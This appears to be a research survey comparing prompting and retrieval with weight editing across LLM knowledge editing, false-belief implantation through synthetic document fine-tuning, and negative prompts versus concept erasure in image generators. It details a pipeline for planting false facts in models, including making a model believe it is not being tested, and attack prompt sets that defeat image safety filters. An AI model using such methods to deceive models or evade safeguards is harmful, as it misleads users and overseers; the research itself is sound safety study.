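A prompt can't hold every correction a large service needs, so the system must first retrieve the relevant ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They fed the changes in eight batches to five models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each. For every question, their retrieval baseline added the two most similar stored questions and their answers to the prompt.

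Among the specialized editors tested on Llama-2-7B, ROME and MEMIT ruined the model within a few hundred edits, and WISE fell to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000. Retrieval was almost perfect on the original questions, but this shows only that it could look up stored questions. It correctly answered 78.6% of rewordings and 66.2% of questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Its accuracy on rewordings of older edits declined as the store grew.

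Continual fine-tuning with LoRA also beat the specialized editors. It worked well for about 100,000 edits before the model began to forget, and blending the new weights with the earlier ones after each batch largely prevented this. It still trailed retrieval, but it trained on one batch at a time without returning to earlier ones, a handicap that LocFT-BF avoids.

Retrieval barely helped with chained questions. For example, to answer who makes the product that podcasts are named after, the system needs one fact linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple. The iPod isn't named in the question, so the search easily misses the second fact. The search found both facts in only 10% of cases, and even then the models had trouble combining them. MeLLo answers one step before searching for the next, which should make both facts easier to find.

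Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on a small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their retrieval baseline, SCR, comes from *Knowledge Updating?* (2025). It confirms that a retrieved fact is relevant before adding it to the prompt. These are the results after a long sequence of ZsRE edits:

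| Method | Original question | Rewording | Unrelated question | Consequence of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR leads by a very wide margin, but the only fine-tuning methods Ren and colleagues tested were FT-L and AdaLoRA, not the much stronger LocFT-BF. Their results are therefore much better evidence that retrieval beats locate-then-edit methods than that it beats well-run fine-tuning. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) nevertheless credits methods that change the weights with "more stable performance" than context-based ones. The evidence strongly suggests that ROME and MEMIT are less stable than context-based methods over many edits.

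### Running costs and wrong matches

Stating a new fact in the prompt adds computation to every question, whereas a weight edit adds none once it is in place. Thede and colleagues found that retrieval at most doubled the time per answer, even with all the facts stored. IKE's 32 examples add more computation, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tries to replace them with a much shorter learned prompt.

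Whether the delay from retrieval matters depends on traffic. LocFT-BF takes about 270 seconds to make 1,000 edits. If retrieval added 0.01 seconds to each answer (a hypothetical figure), the total delay would match that editing time after 27,000 questions. A busy chatbot would reach that number quickly, but an internal company tool might not reach it before the facts changed again.

Retrieval can also supply a fact that doesn't apply, and a stricter threshold may not catch the mistake. When Singh raised the confidence required for a match from 0.85 to 0.97, no decisions changed, because the system's confidence in its wrong matches was already above 0.97. Comparing the best match with its closest alternatives worked better.

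Singh's claim that current benchmarks can't reward a system for ignoring irrelevant edits is too broad. CounterFact's neighbor questions do reward this, which is why IKE's score fell sharply without the examples that teach it to ignore such edits. But the tests behind Singh's claim do have a serious gap, because ignoring the stored fact was never the only way to get the right answer in any of the 1,689 questions.

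### Old beliefs and unchanged weights

The original fact remains in the model and can compete with the one in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that ROME cut the probability of the original answer by more than half for 99.3% of facts, while IKE did so for 50.5%. They consider IKE's lower rate an advantage, since a model that learns of a new president should still know who held the office before. But when the edit corrects an error, keeping the original answer is a disadvantage.

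Weight edits don't reliably settle the conflict either. Ren and colleagues found that edited reasoning models often returned to the outdated fact while working through a question. Neither experiment tested whether a model keeps its new belief when a user argues against it.

Stating the new fact in the prompt does not help when the weights must change, as when a developer publishes a model for download. People who download it will run it without the developer's list of corrections.

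In such cases, a prompt can still provide the training signal. Gao and colleagues wrote a short background story around each new fact and gave it to one copy of the model, the teacher. They then trained a second copy, the student, to respond as the teacher did, mostly without seeing the story. Training minimizes

D_KL( p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q) )

where q is a question, c is the story, r is a response, and θ and θ′ are the teacher's and student's weights. D_KL measures how far the student's response probabilities are from the teacher's. The training questions required the model to combine the new fact with things it already knew. The student answered 93.8% of the questions that depended on a new fact and 71.9% of those that combined several, about twice the score of ordinary fine-tuning on the harder kind.

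## Implanting a false belief by prompt, edit or synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model sticks to an implanted false fact when someone argues against it. They implanted the facts using a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit or synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented texts written as if the false fact were true.

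Safety researchers could make a model believe that nobody is testing it, which may show how it would behave in real use. They could also replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, as an alternative to unlearning it. Both uses fail if the model repeats the false fact when asked about it but otherwise acts on what it learned before.

### The facts and the three methods

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the facts by plausibility.

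| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (instead of 350°F) |
| Subtle | 5 | Young children dream only in black and white |
| Event before the model's training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | A revolt against Syria's government failed in December 2024 |

The last group is the easiest because the model has no knowledge of the real events and tended to favor the false versions even before editing. One item in the published list, the June 2025 attacks on two Minnesota lawmakers, really happened and was probably included by mistake.

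Each fact came with a several-paragraph story about a world where it is true. In the cake story, bakers also use frozen butter and add boiling water to the batter.

For the prompting method, the researchers had Claude write 20 system prompts per fact and kept the one that worked best when the model read the true and false stories side by side and had to choose the more likely one. For AlphaEdit, they split the story into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit, such as changing "350F" to "450F" after "The optimal temperature for cake baking is".

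The documents took more work:

1. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
2. It comes up with specific ideas for each kind. For cakes, one might be a training manual for a hotel kitchen.
3. It writes each document in full, at about 500 tokens.
4. It criticizes and rewrites each draft so that the document agrees with the story and supports the fact more clearly.
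5. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of all 40,000 documents and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
6. They fine-tune the chat model on the mixture, using LoRA.

The loss is the one that developers use in a model's original training:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and the sum covers every token except those in the marker. The model therefore learns to predict whole documents, whereas Gangadhar and Stratos trained only on the answer to each edit.

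The marker and the web pages are meant to stop the model from bringing up the fact where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. The model learns to start writing about the fact mainly when the marker is present, but it still learns the content.

### Does the model use the fact?

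Slocum and colleagues define belief depth by three properties: whether the model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, whether it still treats the fact as true when challenged, and whether it represents the fact internally the way it represents true statements.

Slocum and colleagues measured the first property in three ways. They gave the model tasks that involve the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, which needs a default temperature. They asked about consequences of the fact, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for rough numerical estimates several steps removed from the fact, for example a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

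Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false story or the true one. In the practical tasks, the researchers dropped ambiguous answers, so the score is

belief rate = F / (F + T)

where F counts answers that fit the false story and T counts those that fit the true one. If 30 answers out of 100 fit the false story, 10 fit the true one and 60 are unclear, the belief rate is 75%.

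Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on all three kinds of question, though less well on practical tasks involving egregiously false facts. Editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed. Some of the effects extended to distantly related topics. For instance, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

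However, a model may mention a fact without reasoning from it. One false story claimed that traders unconsciously prefer prices at Fibonacci ratios. Slocum and colleagues asked the models to estimate the tuition revenue from graduate programs that combine psychology and finance. The document-trained model answered $66.0 million, the prompted model $23.0 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. The prompted model cited the false theory as a reason for demand, yet its estimate was almost the same as that of the edited model, which ignored the theory. These are single answers, so the gap could be due to chance, but they show how a model could pass the test without the fact affecting its conclusion.

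The judging may also favor document fine-tuning. Under the judge's instructions for questions about consequences, an answer that doesn't mention the false fact generally counts as agreeing with the true story. A model that brings up the fact too readily therefore scores higher, and document-trained models still mentioned their facts somewhat more often than the original model. This probably explains only part of their success, because the marker and web pages made such mentions much rarer without greatly weakening the belief.

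### Does the fact survive a challenge?

In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the false fact. In the third, a second language model argued against the false fact over four turns.

The prompted models often gave up the false facts. The document-trained models usually kept them, except for some egregious ones. AlphaEdit did poorly here too.

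In the Kansas example, the prompted model first answered that voters had passed the amendment by 52% to 48%. The researchers then told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written this answer, and it replied that voters had defeated the amendment, with 59% against. Given the same challenge, the document-trained model raised a confused objection about a detail and repeated that the amendment had passed.

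Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. On the cake question, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. Across the six facts, its reasoning switched between the implanted claim and the true one in at most 10% of cases.

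But the same model can pass one test and fail another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. This result fits well with the argument in *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that anyone could check.

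Document-trained models also gave up the false belief when a web search appeared to return the full true story. A search that returned the false story shifted the unmodified model about as much, which shows how strongly models respond to search results in general. It also suggests that the prompting baseline could have been stronger. Of the ways Slocum and colleagues presented a story to the model, the search result had the strongest effect and the system prompt the weakest, but the main comparison used only system prompts.

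*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the concern that the document-trained models may just be playing a role, and adds that checking an implanted belief is no easier than checking any other belief. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple role-play. They told an unmodified model to pretend that the false fact was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It abandoned the subtle false facts and the false events set before the cutoff much more often than the document-trained models did.

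### What the activations show

To look for belief inside the model, Slocum and colleagues used probes of the kind that Lynch and colleagues had applied to the Harry Potter model. A probe computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations at the last token of a statement, and w and b come from training on statements already known to be true or false. They trained it on ordinary facts, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant, then applied it to the implanted ones. The cake fact passes if the probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

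Apart from the most egregious facts, most passed this test whether the researchers had used a prompt or documents, so the test gives little reason to prefer documents.

A stricter test did separate them. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out, so the probe could learn whatever distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths. The only false facts it failed to detect had been implanted by training on documents. It missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it, but recognized the less plausible ones as false.

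The probe's ability to recognize an implanted belief doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have detected the style of the synthetic documents. These documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe relied partly on features related to how normal or unusual something is.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a clearer difference on Qwen3-8B. They translated activations in the middle layers into the words those activations made more likely, then counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The count rose well above normal when the original model had a false fact in its prompt, but not when a model had been trained on documents about that fact. This supports Slocum and colleagues' view that a prompt changes what a model says more than what it believes.

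### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit replaces one short answer with another, so it is poorly suited to implanting a story of several paragraphs. Slocum and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Kansas vote. The sentence "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the year, state and topic makes the sentence long, and the activations that AlphaEdit uses to represent the amendment then also reflect all the words before it. The edit attaches the new answer to that whole phrase instead of to the amendment.

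They tried many phrasings and then many rewrites of each claim to get AlphaEdit to work, but extra rewrites brought no consistent gain. A better editor was available, however. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of paragraph-length edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 26.8 for overlap with the correct answer, barely above the unedited model's 23.7. AnyEdit, an editor for long text, and fine-tuning with well-chosen settings both came close to 100. *AnyEdit++* (2026) likewise distinguishes AlphaEdit and MEMIT from the editors meant for long text.

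The result is therefore good evidence that AlphaEdit can't implant a story, but weak evidence about specialized editing in general. The comparison didn't test whether AnyEdit's near-perfect recall holds up in a debate or affects a bakery's budget. With single-sentence facts, AlphaEdit would surely have done better on direct questions. It would probably still have done poorly on indirect ones, because it hardly improved on the unedited model in Singh's test of an edit's consequences.

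Document fine-tuning may also have had an advantage because Slocum and colleagues developed their recipe on the Llama model used in the main tests. On Gemma and Qwen 3 models, two of the belief scores were sometimes about 20% lower. However, belief generally stayed level or grew with model size in models from 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

### What varied documents add to paraphrases

The loss is ordinary, so the gain over other fine-tuning has to come from the data. Slocum and colleagues tested this by fixing the number of training texts at 40,000 and changing how varied they were, from paraphrases of a single story to documents written from many different instructions.

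On direct questions, the paraphrases did about as well as the varied documents. Variety made a large difference only on tests of whether the model used the fact elsewhere. The elaborate pipeline is therefore needed if a developer wants the smart oven's code to change, but adds little if the model only has to answer "450°F". Earlier comparisons of model editing would mostly have missed this benefit because they use the original question and a few rewordings.

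The paraphrases differ from the documents in variety, and they also lack the form of an article or a textbook. A second experiment partly separates these two differences. Plain explanatory texts that supported the fact, without any invented setting, did worse than documents with the same total number of tokens, so form seems to matter as well.

The documents' realism mattered much less than whether they agreed with the story and directly supported the fact. Replacing invented experts with famous institutions, or removing all the names, made no clear difference. Even a notice at the top of each document calling it false reduced belief only in egregious facts.

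*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) also finds, as its main result, that training models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. Discussing the paper, a member of the team describes rough early tests with retracted scientific papers. Some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the topic, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. This could also be because the training data included copies of the paper from before its retraction.

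Training on chats in which the model was instructed to pretend that the fact was true did prevent it from forming the belief. Once the researchers removed those instructions, the model answered truthfully. The training had taught it to pretend, which is further evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on documents does something else.

### Later results with document fine-tuning

Sutradhar and Roger repeated most of the tests of use and challenge on 25 new facts, with 10,000 documents for each. Roger had helped develop the original document method, so the replication isn't fully independent. Beliefs implanted with documents again held up best under challenge, and a plain prompt did badly.

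Their scoring penalizes prompting, however, because an answer counts as belief only if the model acts on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. In one test with 80 facts, the original model went along with the prompt in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of all answers did so without citing the prompt. For a company correcting an outdated fact, an answer that cites the prompt is not a failure. The 30% is also low, but the prompt only stated the fact and was not the best of 20 attempts at persuasion.

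Others have found it harder to make document-trained models act on what they learned. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe models at the safety company Apollo Research that recalled a fact when asked but ignored it during the tasks that mattered. To fix this, they dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages too. Both help keep a model from mentioning the fact everywhere, so there seems to be a trade-off between using a fact too rarely and raising it too often. Putting the test's own prompts in front of the training documents worked best, though not on every model, and it makes success on that test much less impressive.

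*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar failure. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude on directly related questions but not its behavior on practical tasks. Those documents were meant to shift opinions, but a factual claim, such as an oven temperature, may carry over to tasks more easily.

Document fine-tuning can also damage the model. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2% to 10% of one model's answers trailed off into gibberish, and that scores fell on tests of general knowledge and following instructions. Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss on three general benchmarks, but their document-trained models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as an imaginary river.

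### Is this still a simple baseline?

The training step is simple fine-tuning, but the data are expensive. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per fact to generate 20 million tokens of documents with one model, or $16 with a cheaper one. At $80 per fact, documents for 3,000 facts would cost $240,000, excluding training. LocFT-BF makes that many short edits in minutes, though nobody has tested how deep those edits go.

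Plausible false facts can be implanted with relatively few documents. Belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Repeating a small set for the same number of training steps also worked well, and 2,000 documents would cost only about $4. Egregious false facts need more varied documents. One of them claimed that programmers widely use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. Belief in this claim was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but only 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

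Document fine-tuning is therefore a simple algorithm that takes a lot of resources to run. It makes sense for implanting a few important beliefs that must affect how a model acts, but is excessive for correcting thousands of names and dates. It is still the right baseline to beat for a new editor that is said to change what a model believes, ideally with both methods given the same documents.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to use a single training run for many facts instead of training separately on each one. They trained a model on documents about many different facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt before it, so that a developer could later implant a new fact just by stating it in the prompt. On simple questions about facts the model had never seen, the belief rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. The trained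 model also kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. But when users pushed back, it abandoned the implanted fact more often than a model trained on documents about that fact alone.

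## Negative prompts and concept erasure in image generators

Developers who want an image generator to stop producing nudity, a living artist's style or a particular object also have to choose between changing the model's weights and steering it from outside. Concept erasure changes the weights to remove the unwanted concept. A negative prompt requires no training and is text that names what the generator should steer away from while it makes an image. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose weights anyone can download.

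### How text steers an image

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, often about 50. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image, and a program called the sampler subtracts part of it. The early steps settle the overall composition and the later ones add detail. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into a full picture at the end.

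The model learned to do this by predicting noise that its developers had added to captioned images. They sometimes left out the caption, so the model can also make a prediction for an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance combines the predictions with and without the user's prompt:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s [ε(p) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(p) is the noise predicted with the user's prompt, ε(∅) is the noise predicted with an empty prompt, and ε̂ is the combination that the sampler uses. The guidance scale s, often 7.5, multiplies the difference between the two predictions. For example, if one number in the prediction is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.3 with "a beach", the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

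A negative prompt, n, takes the place of the empty prompt:

ε̂ = ε(n) + s [ε(p) − ε(n)]

If the model predicts 0.4 for "people", the guided value for a beach without people is 0.4 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.35, well away from 0.4. Using the negative prompt takes no extra time because the model still makes two predictions per step.

### Steering only where needed

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, developed a more selective version, SLD. It adds a third prediction, ε(S), for a list of unsafe subjects such as violence and nudity:

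ε̂ = ε(∅) + s [ε(p) − ε(∅) − μ (ε(S) − ε(∅))]

The factor μ has a separate value for each number in the prediction. It is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the unsafe one by at least a chosen threshold, so SLD does not change those numbers. Elsewhere, μ can rise to 1. SLD can also start after several steps, so that the composition forms first, and its correction is stronger when successive steps need the same correction.

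SLD has four recommended settings, ranging from "weak" to "max". At the max setting, it starts immediately and acts almost everywhere. Schramowski and colleagues found that the result often resembles that of a plain negative prompt.

"Safe Latent Diffusion: Mitigating Inappropriate Degeneration in Diffusion Models" tested its method, SLD, on I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts likely to produce inappropriate images. Searching these prompts for forbidden words would achieve little, because a text classifier rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. Automatic detectors flagged 39% of the images from the unmodified model. SLD lowered this to 29% at its weakest setting, 19% and 13% at the next two, and 9% at its strongest. Using a negative prompt that listed the same unsafe subjects instead lowered it to 18%.

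The plain negative prompt was therefore about as effective as SLD's medium setting. Only SLD's two strongest settings did better, although Schramowski and colleagues write that negative prompting does worse than SLD. They also object that it changes images more than necessary and that users need negative prompts for their own purposes. The second problem seems easy to fix, since a service could add its list to the user's negative prompt. The first may be real, but they measured image quality only for SLD, so their figures don't show which method did less damage for the same amount of suppression.

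### Training a negative prompt into the weights

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, proposed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes the model so that the sampler needs no special instructions. For a concept c, such as "Van Gogh", they train the model's prediction towards this target:

ε(∅) − η [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

A frozen copy of the original model supplies both predictions, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training requires only the name of the concept, with no supplied images, because the model generates the partially denoised images it trains on.

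ESD's training target can be rearranged as (1 + η) ε(∅) − η ε(c). The negative-prompt formula gives the same expression when the user's prompt is empty, the negative prompt is c and the guidance scale is 1 + η. With η at 1, ESD trains the model to respond to "Van Gogh" as the original would respond to an empty prompt with "Van Gogh" as the negative prompt and a scale of 2. ESD and its negative-prompt baseline therefore use the same signal, and the experiments mainly test whether it works better when trained into the weights or applied during sampling.

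*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) also treats negative prompts, SLD and ESD as forms of negative guidance, and speculates that this shared basis limits how well they can remove a concept as widespread as nudity.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the image. It suits erasing the styles of named artists, because it has little effect on prompts that don't mention them. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

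### Erasing with a formula

Unified concept editing (UCE) changes the cross-attention layers without any training. These layers contain matrices that translate the numbers representing each word into a form the image layers can use. UCE chooses a new matrix W so that the unwanted concept produces the output of a harmless one, such as "art" instead of "Van Gogh". Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe this as a least-squares problem. Together with the terms that protect other concepts, it is

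minimize a Σ ‖W c_erase − W₀ c_target‖² + b Σ ‖W c_keep − W₀ c_keep‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, and each c is the list of numbers that represents a word or phrase. The settings a, b and λ control the weight given to erasing the concept, preserving a chosen list of others and keeping the matrix close to the original. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, uses 1, 1 and 0.5. A formula gives the edited matrix in one step, much as in MEMIT, which edits many facts at once.

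An edit can change the outputs for concepts that aren't on the protected list, as an invented example shows. Suppose W₀ is (3, 5) and "Van Gogh" is (1, 1), so the original output is 8. The edit should change this to 5 and keep the output for "Picasso", which is (1, 0), at 3. Without the λ term, the edited weights are (3, 2). If "Monet" is (0, 1) and isn't on the list, its output falls from 5 to 2.

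### Results on ordinary prompts

Gandikota and colleagues tested style removal on five modern artists and art series. Thirteen participants looked at five real works and a sixth image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, close to the 3.85 for real works. The average fell to 2.22 with a negative prompt, 2.00 with SLD and 1.12 with ESD-x. ESD-x therefore removed the styles most effectively, and it also interfered least with the styles of other artists.

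"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" compared ESD-u with SLD for removing nudity, but not with a plain negative prompt. The original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, and ESD-u cut this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, produced 417. Raising the erasure strength η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but the loss in how often a classifier recognized ordinary objects in the images also grew, from 7% to 34%.

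*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya et al., 2024) compared plain negative prompts with ESD and UCE. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. The other columns are percentages, where lower is better for erased concepts and higher is better for the rest.

| Method | Nudity on I2P | FID | Van Gogh recognized | Other styles | Erased object | Other objects |
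|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Negative prompt | 0.7 | 18.3 | 47.4 | 82.7 | 19.4 | 56.9 |
| ESD | 2.9 | 18.2 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 12.6 | 63.2 |
| UCE | 0.9 | 18.0 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 2.6 | 79.8 |

The negative prompt was most clearly competitive on nudity, where it beat ESD and matched UCE, with similar image quality. Its wording may have helped. Jain and colleagues used eight terms, including some of the body parts that the detector flags, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had trained ESD on the single word "nudity".

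The negative prompt also removed Van Gogh's style more often than ESD or UCE did, but it damaged other styles more. This result is hard to reconcile with ESD's success in the user study. Both experiments included the painter Kelly McKernan. GPT-4o, which judged the styles for Jain and colleagues, recognized McKernan's in 70% of the original model's images and in 81% after ESD-x. An erasure method is unlikely to have strengthened the style, so either GPT-4o's judgments were unreliable or this run of ESD failed. Several of the percentages also imply no more than about 20 images per result. The user study seems better evidence on ESD, though it was small too.

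When the target was an object, the negative prompt did worse than both methods that change the model's weights. It left more of the unwanted objects in the images and damaged other objects more. UCE did best by a wide margin, partly because it uses a list of concepts to preserve.

That advantage didn't carry over to another benchmark, of 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, used in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026). UCE removed the targets in at least 94% of cases, but a classifier then recognized only 60% of the other styles and 39% of the other objects. ESD preserved both better, with 81% and 56%.

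### Damage to similar concepts

Erasing the concept of cats from an image generator shouldn't affect its images of tigers. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench to test for such side effects. The benchmark covers more than 100 concepts and four kinds of relationship: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of the same category (such as goldfish and guppies) and things people often mention together (such as the sun and the moon).

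The tests covered five methods that change the weights. One, AdvUnlearn, uses prompts designed to defeat erasure to fine-tune the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. For three of the five methods, the table shows how often an image classifier recognized the requested concept.

| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
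| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

UCE best preserved concepts similar to its targets but erased the targets least completely. Its images often had visible flaws even when they showed the right thing. Eleven people compared pairs of images of concepts meant to survive and generally preferred the original model's for overall quality and lack of distortion.

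Explicitly protecting similar concepts helped only partly. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added animals such as tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to keep, images of those animals improved, but cats gradually reappeared. Removing dangerous virology from a language model while keeping ordinary virology is difficult in much the same way.

EraseBench doesn't test negative prompts, so it can't show whether they do less damage than concept erasure. Jain and colleagues' results on objects suggest that they can do more. But those tests applied the negative prompt to every request, including requests for unrelated objects. A service could instead add it only when a filter flags the request, whereas a change to the weights affects every image.

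### When a negative prompt stops pushing

Some prompts are designed to get around these protections, often without naming the forbidden subject. Jain and colleagues explain why such prompts can defeat a negative prompt. Call the distance between the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt the gap, δ:

δ = ‖ε(p) − ε(n)‖

Subtracting ε(n) from both sides of the negative-prompt formula shows how far the guided prediction ends up from the unwanted one:

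‖ε̂ − ε(n)‖ = s δ

With a guidance scale of 7.5, a gap of 4 gives a repulsion of 30, and a gap of 0.2 gives 1.5. If the gap is zero, the guided prediction is ε(n), so the model draws what the negative prompt was supposed to prevent. A prompt can cause this even if it shares no words with the negative prompt, because the gap depends only on the model's predictions.

The same problem could arise when a prompt asks for the forbidden thing. If the prompt is "Image of a golf ball" and the negative prompt is "golf ball", the two predictions may be quite close. This may be why a classifier still recognized golf balls in 46% of the images, though negative prompting removed French horns completely.

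Jain and colleagues measured the gap during image generation. With prompts designed to produce nudity, the gap was below 1 in 39% of cases, compared with 10% with ordinary prompts.

On one set of attack prompts, raising the guidance scale from 7.5 to 20 increased the share that succeeded from 28% to 49% and reduced image quality. A larger scale can't create a push where the gap is zero. Where some gap remains, it amplifies the attacker's influence on the image as well as the push.

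### Falling back on the empty prompt

Jain and colleagues' repair, TraSCE, has two parts. The first brings back the empty prompt as the starting point:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s [ε(p) − ε(n)]

If the gap closes, the result is now ε(∅), the prediction for no prompt, instead of the prediction for nudity. Other researchers had already used this formula to combine prompts, but not as a defense.

The second part deliberately closes the gap when it is already small. At each step, TraSCE adjusts the noisy image x to reduce a loss:

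L = −exp(−δ² / 2σ²)

x ← x − λ ∇L

∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, λ sets the size of the adjustment, and σ sets how small the gap must be before the adjustment matters. With σ at 1, the exponential multiplies the adjustment by 0.98 for a gap of 0.2 but by only 0.0003 for a gap of 4, so the adjustment should barely affect most ordinary requests.

The table shows how often, in percent, four published sets of attack prompts produced nudity. For Ring-A-Bell, it gives results for the middle of three prompt lengths.

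| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnLearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.4 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 69.7 |
| Negative prompt | 28.4 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 7.8 |
| ESD | 29.5 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| UCE | 9.5 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| TraSCE | 2.1 | 16.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The plain negative prompt was not consistently worse than ESD or UCE under attack, though it did badly on MMA-Diffusion. TraSCE did better than the plain negative prompt on every attack set and beat ESD and UCE on most of them. AdvUnlearn did best, but its images matched ordinary prompts somewhat less closely, and EraseBench shows how much it can damage concepts similar to the erased one.

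Much of TraSCE's gain comes from changing the formula. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts in the table, restoring the empty prompt cut the success rate from 28.4% to 10.5%, and the adjustment step then cut it to 2.1%. The new formula raises the time per image from 5.5 to 6.8 seconds because it needs a third prediction, while the full method takes 14.3 seconds. Future papers could use the new formula alone as a stronger baseline.

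TraSCE has clear limits. On violence, it lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 50.0%, which is still high but far better than the plain negative prompt (94.8%), UCE (89.8%) or ESD (86.0%). On objects, it removed the target almost completely but cut recognition of other objects to 55.8%, slightly below the plain negative prompt. The attack prompts were also fixed in advance, so these results don't show how TraSCE would perform against prompts designed specifically to defeat it.

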